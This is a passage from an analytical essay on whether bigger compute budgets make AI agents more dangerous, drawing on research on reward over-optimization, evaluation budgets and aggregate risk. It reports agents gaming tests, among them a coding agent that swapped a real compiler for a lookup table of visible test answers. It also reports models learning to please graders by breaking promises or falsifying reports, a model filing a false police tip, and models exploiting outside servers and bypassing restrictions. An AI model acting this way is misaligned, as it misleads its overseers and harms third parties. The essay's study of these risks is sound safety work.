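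The error from testing with a small budget also tends to grow with each generation of models. Among models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of the best models' time horizon rose about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues attribute the gains at large budgets mainly to newer models solving harder tasks, and solving them more consistently, rather than to lower token use. Newer models still do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks. MIRI finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, although newer models keep improving up to larger budgets.

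If a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, a larger budget won't change that finding, but a finding that the model lacks one holds only for budgets like those in the test. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI put Astra in its "Critical" category for hacking, which larger budgets could not reverse, but judged that it fell short of "High" in AI self-improvement. In some of the tests behind the self-improvement judgement, the model had to speed up code for OpenAI's chips or improve the training of a small language model. A larger budget is most likely to raise scores on tasks like these because they give constant, measurable feedback.

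Astra's hacking tests show how much the time limit can matter. OpenAI told it to break into a widely used, hardened browser, with up to 64 subagents and no expert guidance. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack, which succeeded only against a version that lacked some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A 24-hour test would have found no working attack. The security firm Irregular also tested Astra and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but its targets were different, so budget may not explain the difference in results.

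### Whether companies state their budgets

McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources of benchmark results, including company announcements, leaderboards and system cards, which are the reports on safety and abilities that AI companies publish with new models. Of these sources, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit.

The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2026 give partial information about test budgets. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound and warns that longer runs could reveal more capability. It shows how some hacking scores change with the number of output tokens, which is close to what AISI recommends. For ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, OpenAI mentions a token limit but doesn't state it. For the browser attack, it gives the number of hours and subagents but not the total number of tokens.

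Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a limit of 300 turns for one hacking test and reports ExploitGym results at 2 and 6 hours. It gives no budget for two other tests, finding flaws in open-source software and attacking the Firefox browser. Turns and hours are hard to compare with AISI's budgets, because one turn can use a few hundred tokens or many thousands.

In the 300-turn test, Anthropic also tried a version in which the software automatically prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early without complete success. The average score rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. The improvement is modest, but any deployer could write such a prompt. If a model is safe partly because it tends to stop early, a test without this prompt will overstate its safety.

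### Better ways to test

AISI's main proposal is to report a capability curve, with scores at a range of budgets, so that readers can see whether performance was still rising when the test ended. The institute now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large budgets for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether raising the budget further still lets a model solve harder tasks.

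That check can fail in two ways. As METR points out, some curves may never flatten, so there would be no plateau at which to stop. A curve can also flatten because of the test's design. On FrontierMath, 94% of the runs without feedback ended because the agent kept giving the same answer, and most of the tokens went unused. Better software might have led those agents to try a new approach.

METR adds that an agent expecting to work for a week may plan differently from one expecting a day, so its score one day into a week-long run may misrepresent what it would do with a one-day budget. METR suggests telling agents their budget and the scoring method. It also describes an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a human given the same money. This would show buyers and regulators where more spending on agents stops being competitive with hiring people.

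Forecasts from cheaper runs could reduce the cost of testing. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. However, it remained hard to predict which tasks a new model would solve for the first time, and those tasks matter most for safety.

Their full test runs each of 107 tasks five times, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. At AISI's average of $10 a run, that comes to about $5,400, which any AI company can afford. The same test at a thousand times the budget would cost around $5.4 million for each new model, less than the list price of OpenAI's output on the Navier–Stokes problem. Outside testers with smaller budgets would have to save runs of that size for a few tasks and rely on forecasts for the rest.

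## Whether more effort makes an agent exploit flaws in its goal

A larger budget lets an agent finish longer jobs but also gives it more chances to find ways to score well without doing what its deployer wants. How quickly this becomes a problem depends heavily on how the deployer spends the money.

### The best of many separate attempts

When a deployer buys n separate attempts and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, researchers call the method best-of-n. They measure the pressure it applies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a distance of the same kind as D in the formula by Marklund and colleagues. It compares the attempts that the deployer keeps with those the agent normally produces. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give it as

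KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, rank all possible attempts by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single attempt is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n attempts lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1 when n is large. KL is the average logarithm of this density over the best-of-n attempts. Since ln u averages −1/n over those attempts, the formula follows.

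| Separate attempts | KL | Expected best score, in standard deviations above average (if scores follow a bell curve) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 4.9 |

Going from 10 attempts to 10,000 costs a thousand times as much but raises the KL only about sixfold. This supports the budget argument, because the biggest spenders on AI spend vastly more than most users, but if they buy only separate attempts, the gap in optimization pressure is much smaller than the gap in spending.

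### Runs that learn from feedback

An agent that learns during a run can exceed this limit. Suppose an agent can exploit a flaw in a scoring program only after making ten correct choices in a row, each from ten options. Guessing blindly would take ten billion attempts on average, but an agent that finds out after each choice whether it was right needs at most 100 tries. Going from a one-in-ten-billion chance of producing the sequence to producing it reliably is a KL of about 23, which best-of-n would need about 27 billion attempts to reach.

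Gao and colleagues saw a similar contrast in training. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the behavior the last step produced. Without a penalty to limit it, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps produced about a hundred times the KL. However, they warn against using KL to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL for the same gain in score, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot. The 23 in the example therefore measures how far feedback narrowed the search, but is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is.

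Most long agent runs include feedback, such as error messages or test results. OpenAI's agents on the Navier–Stokes problem also passed findings to one another, so they may have applied far more pressure than 10,000 separate attempts would.

### The over-optimization curve

Optimizing harder for a proxy is harmless as long as the proxy keeps tracking the real goal. Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on when a proxy stops tracking it. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller models to serve as proxies, using 100,000 comparisons the larger model had made between pairs of answers. They then chose answers by the proxies' scores and checked those answers against the larger model's scores.

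True quality first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gain in true quality followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how fast the proxy goes wrong. The researchers chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 attempts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

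The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. If quality peaks at 10 attempts, the whole gain is gone by about 740. If it peaks at 100, some gain remains until about 5 million. With a moderately better proxy, most people who buy separate attempts therefore can't buy enough to lose the whole gain. Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced over-optimization. A larger model choosing the answers did not reach the peak any sooner, but both models in that comparison were from the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues thought them too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately and warned that the pattern might not hold for models that can.

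Later work found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported it for training methods that have no separate model for scoring answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explained how much pressure a proxy can bear. If people have made M comparisons, they prove that the gain in true quality is at most

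σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence, σ is the spread of true quality and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given question. Once K passes the logarithm of the amount of data, the comparisons contain no more information about which answer is best, and further selection mostly selects for noise. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted pattern explained 97–99% of the variation in quality.

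The KL of best-of-n grows with ln n, where n is the number of attempts, and the limit grows with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. A thousand times as many attempts are therefore worthwhile only with about a thousand times as many comparisons. A rich deployer can buy more attempts overnight, but careful human judgements take much longer to collect. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make over-optimization worse, but this is a forecast, because they tested single answers to prompts.

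### Rare but enormous errors

How badly a proxy fails also depends on the size of its rarest errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as the true value plus an error. It distinguishes light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as their size grows.

Suppose half of all attempts are good, with a true value of 1, and the rest are worthless, with a true value of 0. In the light-tailed case, the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the heavy-tailed case, the error is never negative, and the chance that it exceeds x is 1/(1 + x)². The deployer keeps only the attempts with the highest scores.

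| Attempts kept | Share that are good, light-tailed error | Share that are good, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Top 5 in 8 | 64% | 80% |
| Top 1 in 10 | 87% | 65% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 52% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 50.5% |

When a proxy's error is heavy-tailed, an attempt needs a score of about 100 to rank in the top 1 in 10,000. A good attempt needs an error of about 99 to reach that score, and a worthless one needs about 100. Errors of those sizes are almost equally common, so the good attempt is only 2% more likely to rank that high. With light-tailed error, the good attempt is about 70 times more likely to do so. Under mild selection, however, the heavy-tailed proxy does better because most of its errors are small. A tester with a small budget would therefore choose the heavy-tailed proxy, even though it fails when the budget is large.

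Kwa and colleagues prove both patterns in general. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a lighter tail, the average true value falls back to that of unselected attempts as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no ceiling, the average true value grows without limit. Both proofs assume that the error is independent of true value, but the researchers say real systems seem to violate this assumption.

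They also note that a satisficer, which accepts anything above a threshold, could choose at random among acceptable actions. Satisficing therefore protects people only if the threshold is modest. In the example, an agent that stops at the first attempt that scores 100 is almost as likely to deliver a worthless result as a good one.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open models that score answers and found that the scores appeared light-tailed. That is reassuring about this kind of proxy, but it doesn't explain the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed, because independent light-tailed errors would slow the gain in quality without reversing it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores even after they have become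 too long.

An agent with access to its own scoring system can cause much larger errors. The grid agent could alter its simulator to report any number of avoided blackouts, however unsafe the grid is. If a larger budget lets the agent find a way to do this, that discovery may matter more than the thousands of attempts before it.

### Coding agents and their tests

Deployers often judge a coding agent by whether its program passes automated tests, which makes this kind of failure easy to measure. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming jobs, ranging from a small file reader to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined them. The researchers used the gap between the two pass rates to measure how far an agent had worked toward passing the visible tests instead of meeting the specification.

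A longer search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores. With some agents and search methods the gap widened, particularly in the worst cases. A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean the programs got worse, since the visible score may have improved faster than the hidden one. But the result clearly got worse in one case, where an agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The agent first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line lookup table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search software chose it over the real compiler because of its higher score.

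The agent in that case was OpenAI's Codex. Zhao and colleagues spent $30,192 on 596 Codex runs, about $51 each, so almost any deployer could afford a run that produces a fake like this. The fake also didn't depend on heavy tails, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a score with an upper limit can prevent the extreme failure in their theorem, but in this case a faked pass rate of 97% still beat an honest one of 53%.

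Deliberate cheating was rare. Most gaps came from programs whose features worked separately but not together, which may reflect a lack of skill. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but the gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. The biggest spenders tend to give the best models the largest jobs, so for them these trends work against each other.

Agents also seem to prefer exploits that are easy to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the answer to the word game Wordle in an agent's files at six levels of difficulty, from an obvious place to an encrypted file deep in a maze of folders. Agents cheated less often as the answer became harder to reach. Two of the five models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at the others.

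The experiment doesn't show whether a bigger budget would have uncovered the well-hidden answers, because it varied only difficulty. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) made a loophole harder to use during training by replacing a leaked answer with a short calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The models took longer to learn to exploit it, but with enough training their reward ended up close to the maximum in every version.

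### Longer reasoning

More reasoning can make a model less accurate even when there is no flaw to exploit. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models trivial questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and surrounded them with irrelevant numbers or code. When the distractions were numbers, Claude Opus 4 got nearly all the questions right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1 was right in 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

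In another test, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. This resembles over-optimization because the model found plausible signals that didn't track actual grades. When the prompt included real students' grades as examples, most of the problem disappeared.

The evidence on how models behave is weaker. When Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being unplugged, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being unplugged fell from 60% to 47% as reasoning grew longer. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and most of the other safety questions produced flat or noisy results. These were answers to a multiple-choice test, and an agent might act differently. The largest reasoning budget was 16,384 tokens, which would cost about 82 cents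 at GPT-6 Astra's list price, so the study covers only the low end of the spending range.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) studied models that had learned some reward hacking, the researchers' term for exploiting a flawed score. In some Llama and Falcon models, step-by-step reasoning strengthened the internal signals associated with reward hacking. In Qwen models, the effect was weaker or reversed. Longer reasoning therefore worsens some models' conduct on some tasks, but there is no sign that it does so generally.

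### Random failures or a consistent wrong goal

For catastrophic risk, it matters whether long runs fail at random or keep pushing in the same wrong direction. An agent with a consistent wrong goal can build on each step, while random mistakes tend to get in each other's way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

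Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into bias, which repeats on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They measure how incoherent the failures are by the share of error due to variance. They usually took at least 30 samples for each question or task, covering science, coding and safety. Failures became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

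This finding is reassuring about long runs, but it does not directly apply to large budgets. The strong effect came from comparing questions or attempts on which the models happened to reason for longer with those on which they reasoned less. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

Averaging several attempts reduced incoherence further. An average of E attempts has 1/E of the variance of a single attempt but the same bias. If half of the error is bias and half is variance, averaging ten attempts removes 45% of the error, and bias makes up 91% of the rest. A rich deployer can therefore pay to reduce random failures, and the failures that remain will be more consistent. Averaging is less useful when an agent acts in the real world, because the agent often cannot undo one attempt before making the next.

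The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the tasks' goals had no meaningful flaws. They worry that when a goal is badly specified, consistent mistakes would make up most of the error as models improve. Their evidence therefore weakens the fear that agents will invent wrong goals more than the fear that agents will pursue flawed goals they were given.

### Pleasing the grader

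The effort discussed so far has mostly been computation that a deployer buys when using a model. AI companies also apply optimization pressure during training, when an automated grader scores a model's outputs and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, even when its user wants something else. Ordinary behavior rarely reveals this, because the grader usually rewards what the user wants.

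*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on about 20 million tokens of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The direction in which the copies' coding styles differed would show whether the model follows the grader or its users. In some pairs of copies, the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership or with fictional EU laws, instead of with users' preferences.

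The researchers applied this method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed comparatively little between versions when the conflict did not involve the grader.

They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

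The experiment was on versions that OpenAI did not release, and safety training may reduce the tendency. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard methods will remove it, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward also scores well in safety training. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

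None of these experiments tested whether giving a model a larger budget when it is used makes it please its grader more, but they do show a gap in the budget argument. A deployer's budget limits only the effort spent on that deployer's task. The AI company has already trained the model before selling it, and the effects of that training reach every buyer, even one who spends only a dollar.

A larger budget could give such a model more opportunities, though. Højmark and colleagues cite a METR test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. That information would have been no use to an agent that could submit only once.

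Wanting high scores is also a limited goal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, and that separate copies generally don't share a goal. Modest or trivial resources would satisfy many such models, which makes them somewhat like satisficers. Redwood still expects vastly more capable ones to pose an enormous risk of loss of control.

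### The incidents disclosed in October 2026

In October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their agents did things nobody intended. One of Anthropic's involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task in July was to think up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. One page mentioned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips. The model filled in the form with an invented sighting.

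Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred the model from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms. Police software or staff flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The gap in the instructions was as easy to find as the Wordle answer at its easiest level, and filling in a form takes only a few steps, so this misconduct almost certainly did not need a large budget.

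Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Those actions probably took more persistence than a web form, so extra effort may have contributed. They are still consistent with Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic said it did not believe the model had dangerous goals of its own but had seen it willing to take misaligned actions to complete its tasks.

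Some earlier cases at Anthropic were mainly the fault of the test set-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes hacking tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models attacked because the tests asked them to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that, in recent tests run inside its own isolation software, no model broke out to reach outside resources. Models did exploit configuration errors, but they didn't compromise any outside system.

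An AI company that runs agents enough times can encounter very rare misconduct, even if it never gives any one agent a large budget. If an agent does something harmful once in 100 million runs, a tester who tries it a thousand times will almost certainly see nothing, but a company with 481 million transcripts should expect about five cases.

These incidents are evidence against the idea that low spending keeps agents well behaved, but only weak evidence that large budgets make them behave worse, since the clearest case cost little. The budget argument is also about catastrophes, and none of these incidents caused one.

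### Goals that a machine can check

The fake compiler succeeded because its tests covered a limited set of programs. If the agent had needed to formally prove that its compiler handled every valid program correctly, a table of stored answers would have been useless. Better tests can only partly replace such a proof. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

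A pass-or-fail check also prevents extra attempts from making the mix of results worse. Suppose each attempt has a chance g of real success and a chance e of fooling the checker. The share of passes that are false is then

e / (e + g)

More attempts raise the chance of getting a pass but don't make that pass less trustworthy. In the heavy-tailed example, more attempts did increase the share of worthless results, because the deployer kept only the highest scores.

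The share of passes that are false still depends on how hard the task is. If e is one in a million and g is one in a thousand, only 0.1% of passes are false. If a harder task lowers g to one in ten million, 91% are false. Ordinary deployers would give up on such a task, while the biggest spenders might make the millions of attempts needed to get a pass of either kind. They therefore have the most reason to test the checker. For a proof in a language such as Lean, e may be extremely small if the agents cannot tamper with the checker.

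For most work, nobody can formally state the goal. A complete definition of a safe power grid would have to cover storms, repair crews and how many shutdowns people will tolerate. An agent could exploit anything left out of it, and a larger budget would help the agent find those gaps.

A proof checker also does not test how the agents reached their result. It would accept a valid proof even if they had copied it from a mathematician's private files or broken into other people's computers for extra processing power. Only separate measures, such as the isolation in the Navier–Stokes run, can prevent agents from doing these things.

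## How much of the total risk comes from the biggest spenders

If extra effort makes an agent more likely to do harm, each of the biggest spenders is more dangerous than an ordinary deployer. But there are very few of them, so the many small deployers could cause more harm in total. Which group causes more depends on how fast harm rises with effort.

### Adding up the harm

Suppose that n(e) deployers run agents at effort e. Each causes harm with probability q(e), and the harm has size s(e) when it happens. The total expected harm is

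H = Σ n(e) · q(e) · s(e)

where the sum runs over all levels of effort. To keep the calculation simple, let the expected harm per deployer, q(e) · s(e), grow as e^g. If g is 0, effort makes no difference. If g is 1, ten times the effort brings ten times the harm, and if g is 2, it brings a hundred times.

Ramp's June tiers can roughly stand in for effort, although they measure spending per employee, not per task. The table divides 1,000 firms of equal size among the tiers and shows each tier's share of the total harm.

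| Firms | Monthly spending per employee | g = 0 | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | $11.38 | 90% | 50% | 7% | 0.02% |
| 90 | $611 | 9% | 36% | 39% | 6% |
| 10 | $7,449 | 1% | 14% | 53% | 94% |

Real firms don't spend at exactly three levels, but this simplification hardly affects the result. On a lognormal curve that fits the same figures, the top 1% cause 14% of the harm if g is 0.5, 57% if g is 1 and more than 99% if g is 2.

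The 900 ordinary firms together cause more harm than the ten biggest spenders if g is below about 0.7. At that value, spending 655 times as much makes each top firm 90 times as harmful as an ordinary firm, which offsets there being 90 times as many ordinary firms. The top ten cause more than half of all harm once g passes about 0.96.

Above the top 10%, each tenfold fall in the number of firms multiplies a group's total harm by 12.2^g / 10. If that pattern continues further up and g is greater than the tail exponent α of 0.92, each smaller, richer group causes more total harm than the larger group below it.

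Ramp's index leaves out AI companies' use of their own models, and including it could change the result a great deal. Peter Steinberger's team of three at OpenAI used about $435,000 of tokens per person in a month, 58 times the figure for Ramp's top tier. If one deployer at that level joined a group of 100,000 firms with the same mix as in the table, it would cause about 0.1% of the harm when g is 0.5, 3% when g is 1, and 76% when g is 2.

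### What the exponent might be

Nobody has measured g. The research on effort suggests very different values, depending on what we assume harm is proportional to. If harm is proportional to the optimization pressure from separate attempts, going from 10 attempts to 10,000 increases harm only sixfold, so g is about 0.26. If it is proportional to the length of the tasks an agent can finish, AISI's hacking tests imply a g of about 0.65. If every token carries the same small risk, g is exactly 1.

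A single exponent also describes some dangers badly. If a harmful task needs at least $5,000 of effort, ordinary firms cannot cause that harm, and all of it comes from the top tier.

The most direct evidence would come from running the same model on the same tasks at several budgets and counting its harmful actions. AISI already varies budgets to measure ability. AI companies could also sort the incidents in their logs by the size of the run. Even crude counts would help estimate g, because spending varies so widely. If g is 0.5, a firm in the top tier should cause about 26 times as much harm as the median firm, compared with 655 times if g is 1 and about 430,000 times if g is 2.

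Such a comparison would have to account for other differences between deployers. Heavy spenders tend to buy better models and give them larger jobs, and may supervise them more closely. The logs would also contain mostly minor incidents, and an exponent that fits those may be wrong for catastrophes, where the size of the harm could rise with effort much faster than its frequency.

### Small harms that add up

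A million harms of $1 each add as much to the sum as a single harm of $1 million, but in practice the two call for different precautions.

Individual cases of faulty code, spam and false police tips are minor, but their total harm rises with total use, which is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most major developers, rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Part of that increase probably reflects the marketplace's own growing popularity.

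If the rate of harm per token had stayed the same, small harms would have increased along with use. But when Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026, they found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one. A poll like this can miss a small rise, and three months is a short period, but the result is evidence against a sudden surge.

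For small harms, g is probably close to 1, because a token spent on a routine job carries much the same risk whoever pays for it. The top 1% of firms would then cause about half of the total without being unusually reckless. But companies also have time to learn from small harms, since one that notices the first hundred false tips can correct its model before the next thousand.

### A catastrophe that one deployer can cause

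Some harms need only a single failure, so the average deployer's record offers little protection. If n deployers each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, the chance is 9.6% for ten deployers and 63% for a hundred.

Suppose each of the ten biggest spenders in the table has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. By the same formula, if each of the other 990 firms has a one-in-a-million chance, together they contribute only 0.1%. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance, they contribute 9.4%, about as much as the top ten. A safety case can therefore reasonably cover only the biggest spenders if an ordinary deployer is much less than a hundredth as dangerous as one of them.

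A harmful action can happen even when everyone able to take it means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several agents (here, people or organisations) who can each take an action alone and who all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the action's value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. When the true value is negative, the action still happens if just one agent overestimates it by enough, which becomes more likely as the number of agents grows.

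In the paper's example, the true value of acting is −1 and the agents' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten, even though none of them is selfish or biased. One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

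*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because everyone else valued the item less. Budgets for AI agents can produce the same effect. Under the spending rule, the deployer with the highest estimate of a result's value buys the most effort, so the largest run is likely to belong to someone who has overestimated that value. Commercial deployers have another reason to go ahead, since they keep the profit and other people bear much of the risk.

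Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should be more cautious than they would be alone. If true values also follow a bell curve centred on zero, each of two agents should act only when its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only when it is above 1. The agents could also share their reasoning before anyone acts, but people often still disagree after a full discussion, and sharing the information is sometimes dangerous in itself. AI companies racing each other have even less reason to consult one another.

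*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone is mostly good. The model of the curse partly supports this objection, because when an action is beneficial, having many potential actors makes it more likely that at least one will overcome excessive caution and take it. For example, a single rich buyer who pays for a neglected drug search may do a lot of good. The curse is therefore a reason for caution about runs that could cause irreversible harm to others, but a weak argument against large budgets in general.

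### Failures shared by identical copies

The formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes that deployers fail independently, but deployers who use the same model share its flaws. Suppose 100 deployers each have a 1% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one and almost no chance that all 100 deployers fail. If the failures all have the same cause, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail at once. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. Shared failures are worse if society could cope with one failure but not with a hundred, but if even one would be catastrophic, independent failures are worse because at least one is much more likely.

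Use is concentrated enough for shared failures to matter. Zhang and colleagues found that ten model versions earned 88% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in the median week. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone earned more than 80% in early 2025. These figures leave out large enterprise contracts and the AI companies' own consumer products, and revenue gives more weight to heavy buyers than a count of users would.

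Leading versions also lose popularity quickly, with their share of revenue halving within about twelve weeks after the first month of adoption. A flaw in one version therefore has wide exposure for a few months, or longer if the next version inherits it.

Suppose a popular model has learned to treat a certain error message as permission to switch off a backup system. One copy doing this causes a small problem, but if the same message appears on a million systems on the same day, a million backups stop working, even though each agent used only a few cents of computation.

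In such a case, the damage depends on what a typical copy does with a typical budget and on how many copies are running. Testers can reproduce those conditions cheaply, and the results will apply to most of the systems at risk. This is the best reason to watch the median deployer. But a small median budget doesn't guarantee safety. It might stop an agent from finishing a long, harmful project, but an agent can switch off a backup in only a few steps.

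### Rare behavior in very many cheap queries

Ordinary use involves so many queries that it can also produce outcomes too rare for a test to find. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for a way to predict such outcomes before a model's release. They start from the fact that the same query can produce different answers. For each query i, they estimate p_i, the probability that a random answer shows the behavior. The chance of seeing it at least once in n queries is then

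1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers study how the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows. They found that its logarithm moves towards zero in a regular way, and their method assumes that it shrinks by the same fraction with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of a million about 6.5%.

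The researchers fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in a small test set and compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets. In one experiment, they tried to get Claude models to reveal how to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of success among 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They also gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average.

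The total risk was sometimes high even when no single query was likely to produce the behavior. A developer who removes every query that regularly produces the behavior may therefore still release a model that produces it on other queries.

Only modest evidence supports the method at the scale of real use. Jones and colleagues tested increases of up to about a thousandfold in the number of queries, whereas popular models answer billions of queries a day. They also assumed that queries after release resemble those in the test, but attackers adapt and people find new uses. The multiple-choice answers may not match what an agent would do on an open-ended task.

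For a behavior that needs only one answer, the formula gives the same probability whether one deployer pays for a million queries or a million people pay for one each. The consequences may differ greatly, because a deployer searching for that answer will recognise it and use it, while most other people would ignore it. Cheap queries cannot complete a task that needs millions of tokens in one continuous run, so a small budget is an obstacle to such tasks for as long as computation stays expensive.

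### How long a budget limit lasts

If the price of a given amount of effort falls by a factor of r each year, and budgets stay the same, an ordinary deployer can afford what is now a top budget after

T = ln 650 / ln r

years, where 650 is the approximate ratio of spending between Ramp's top 1% and its median firm. If prices halve every year, T is 9.3 years. If they fall tenfold, it is 2.8 years.

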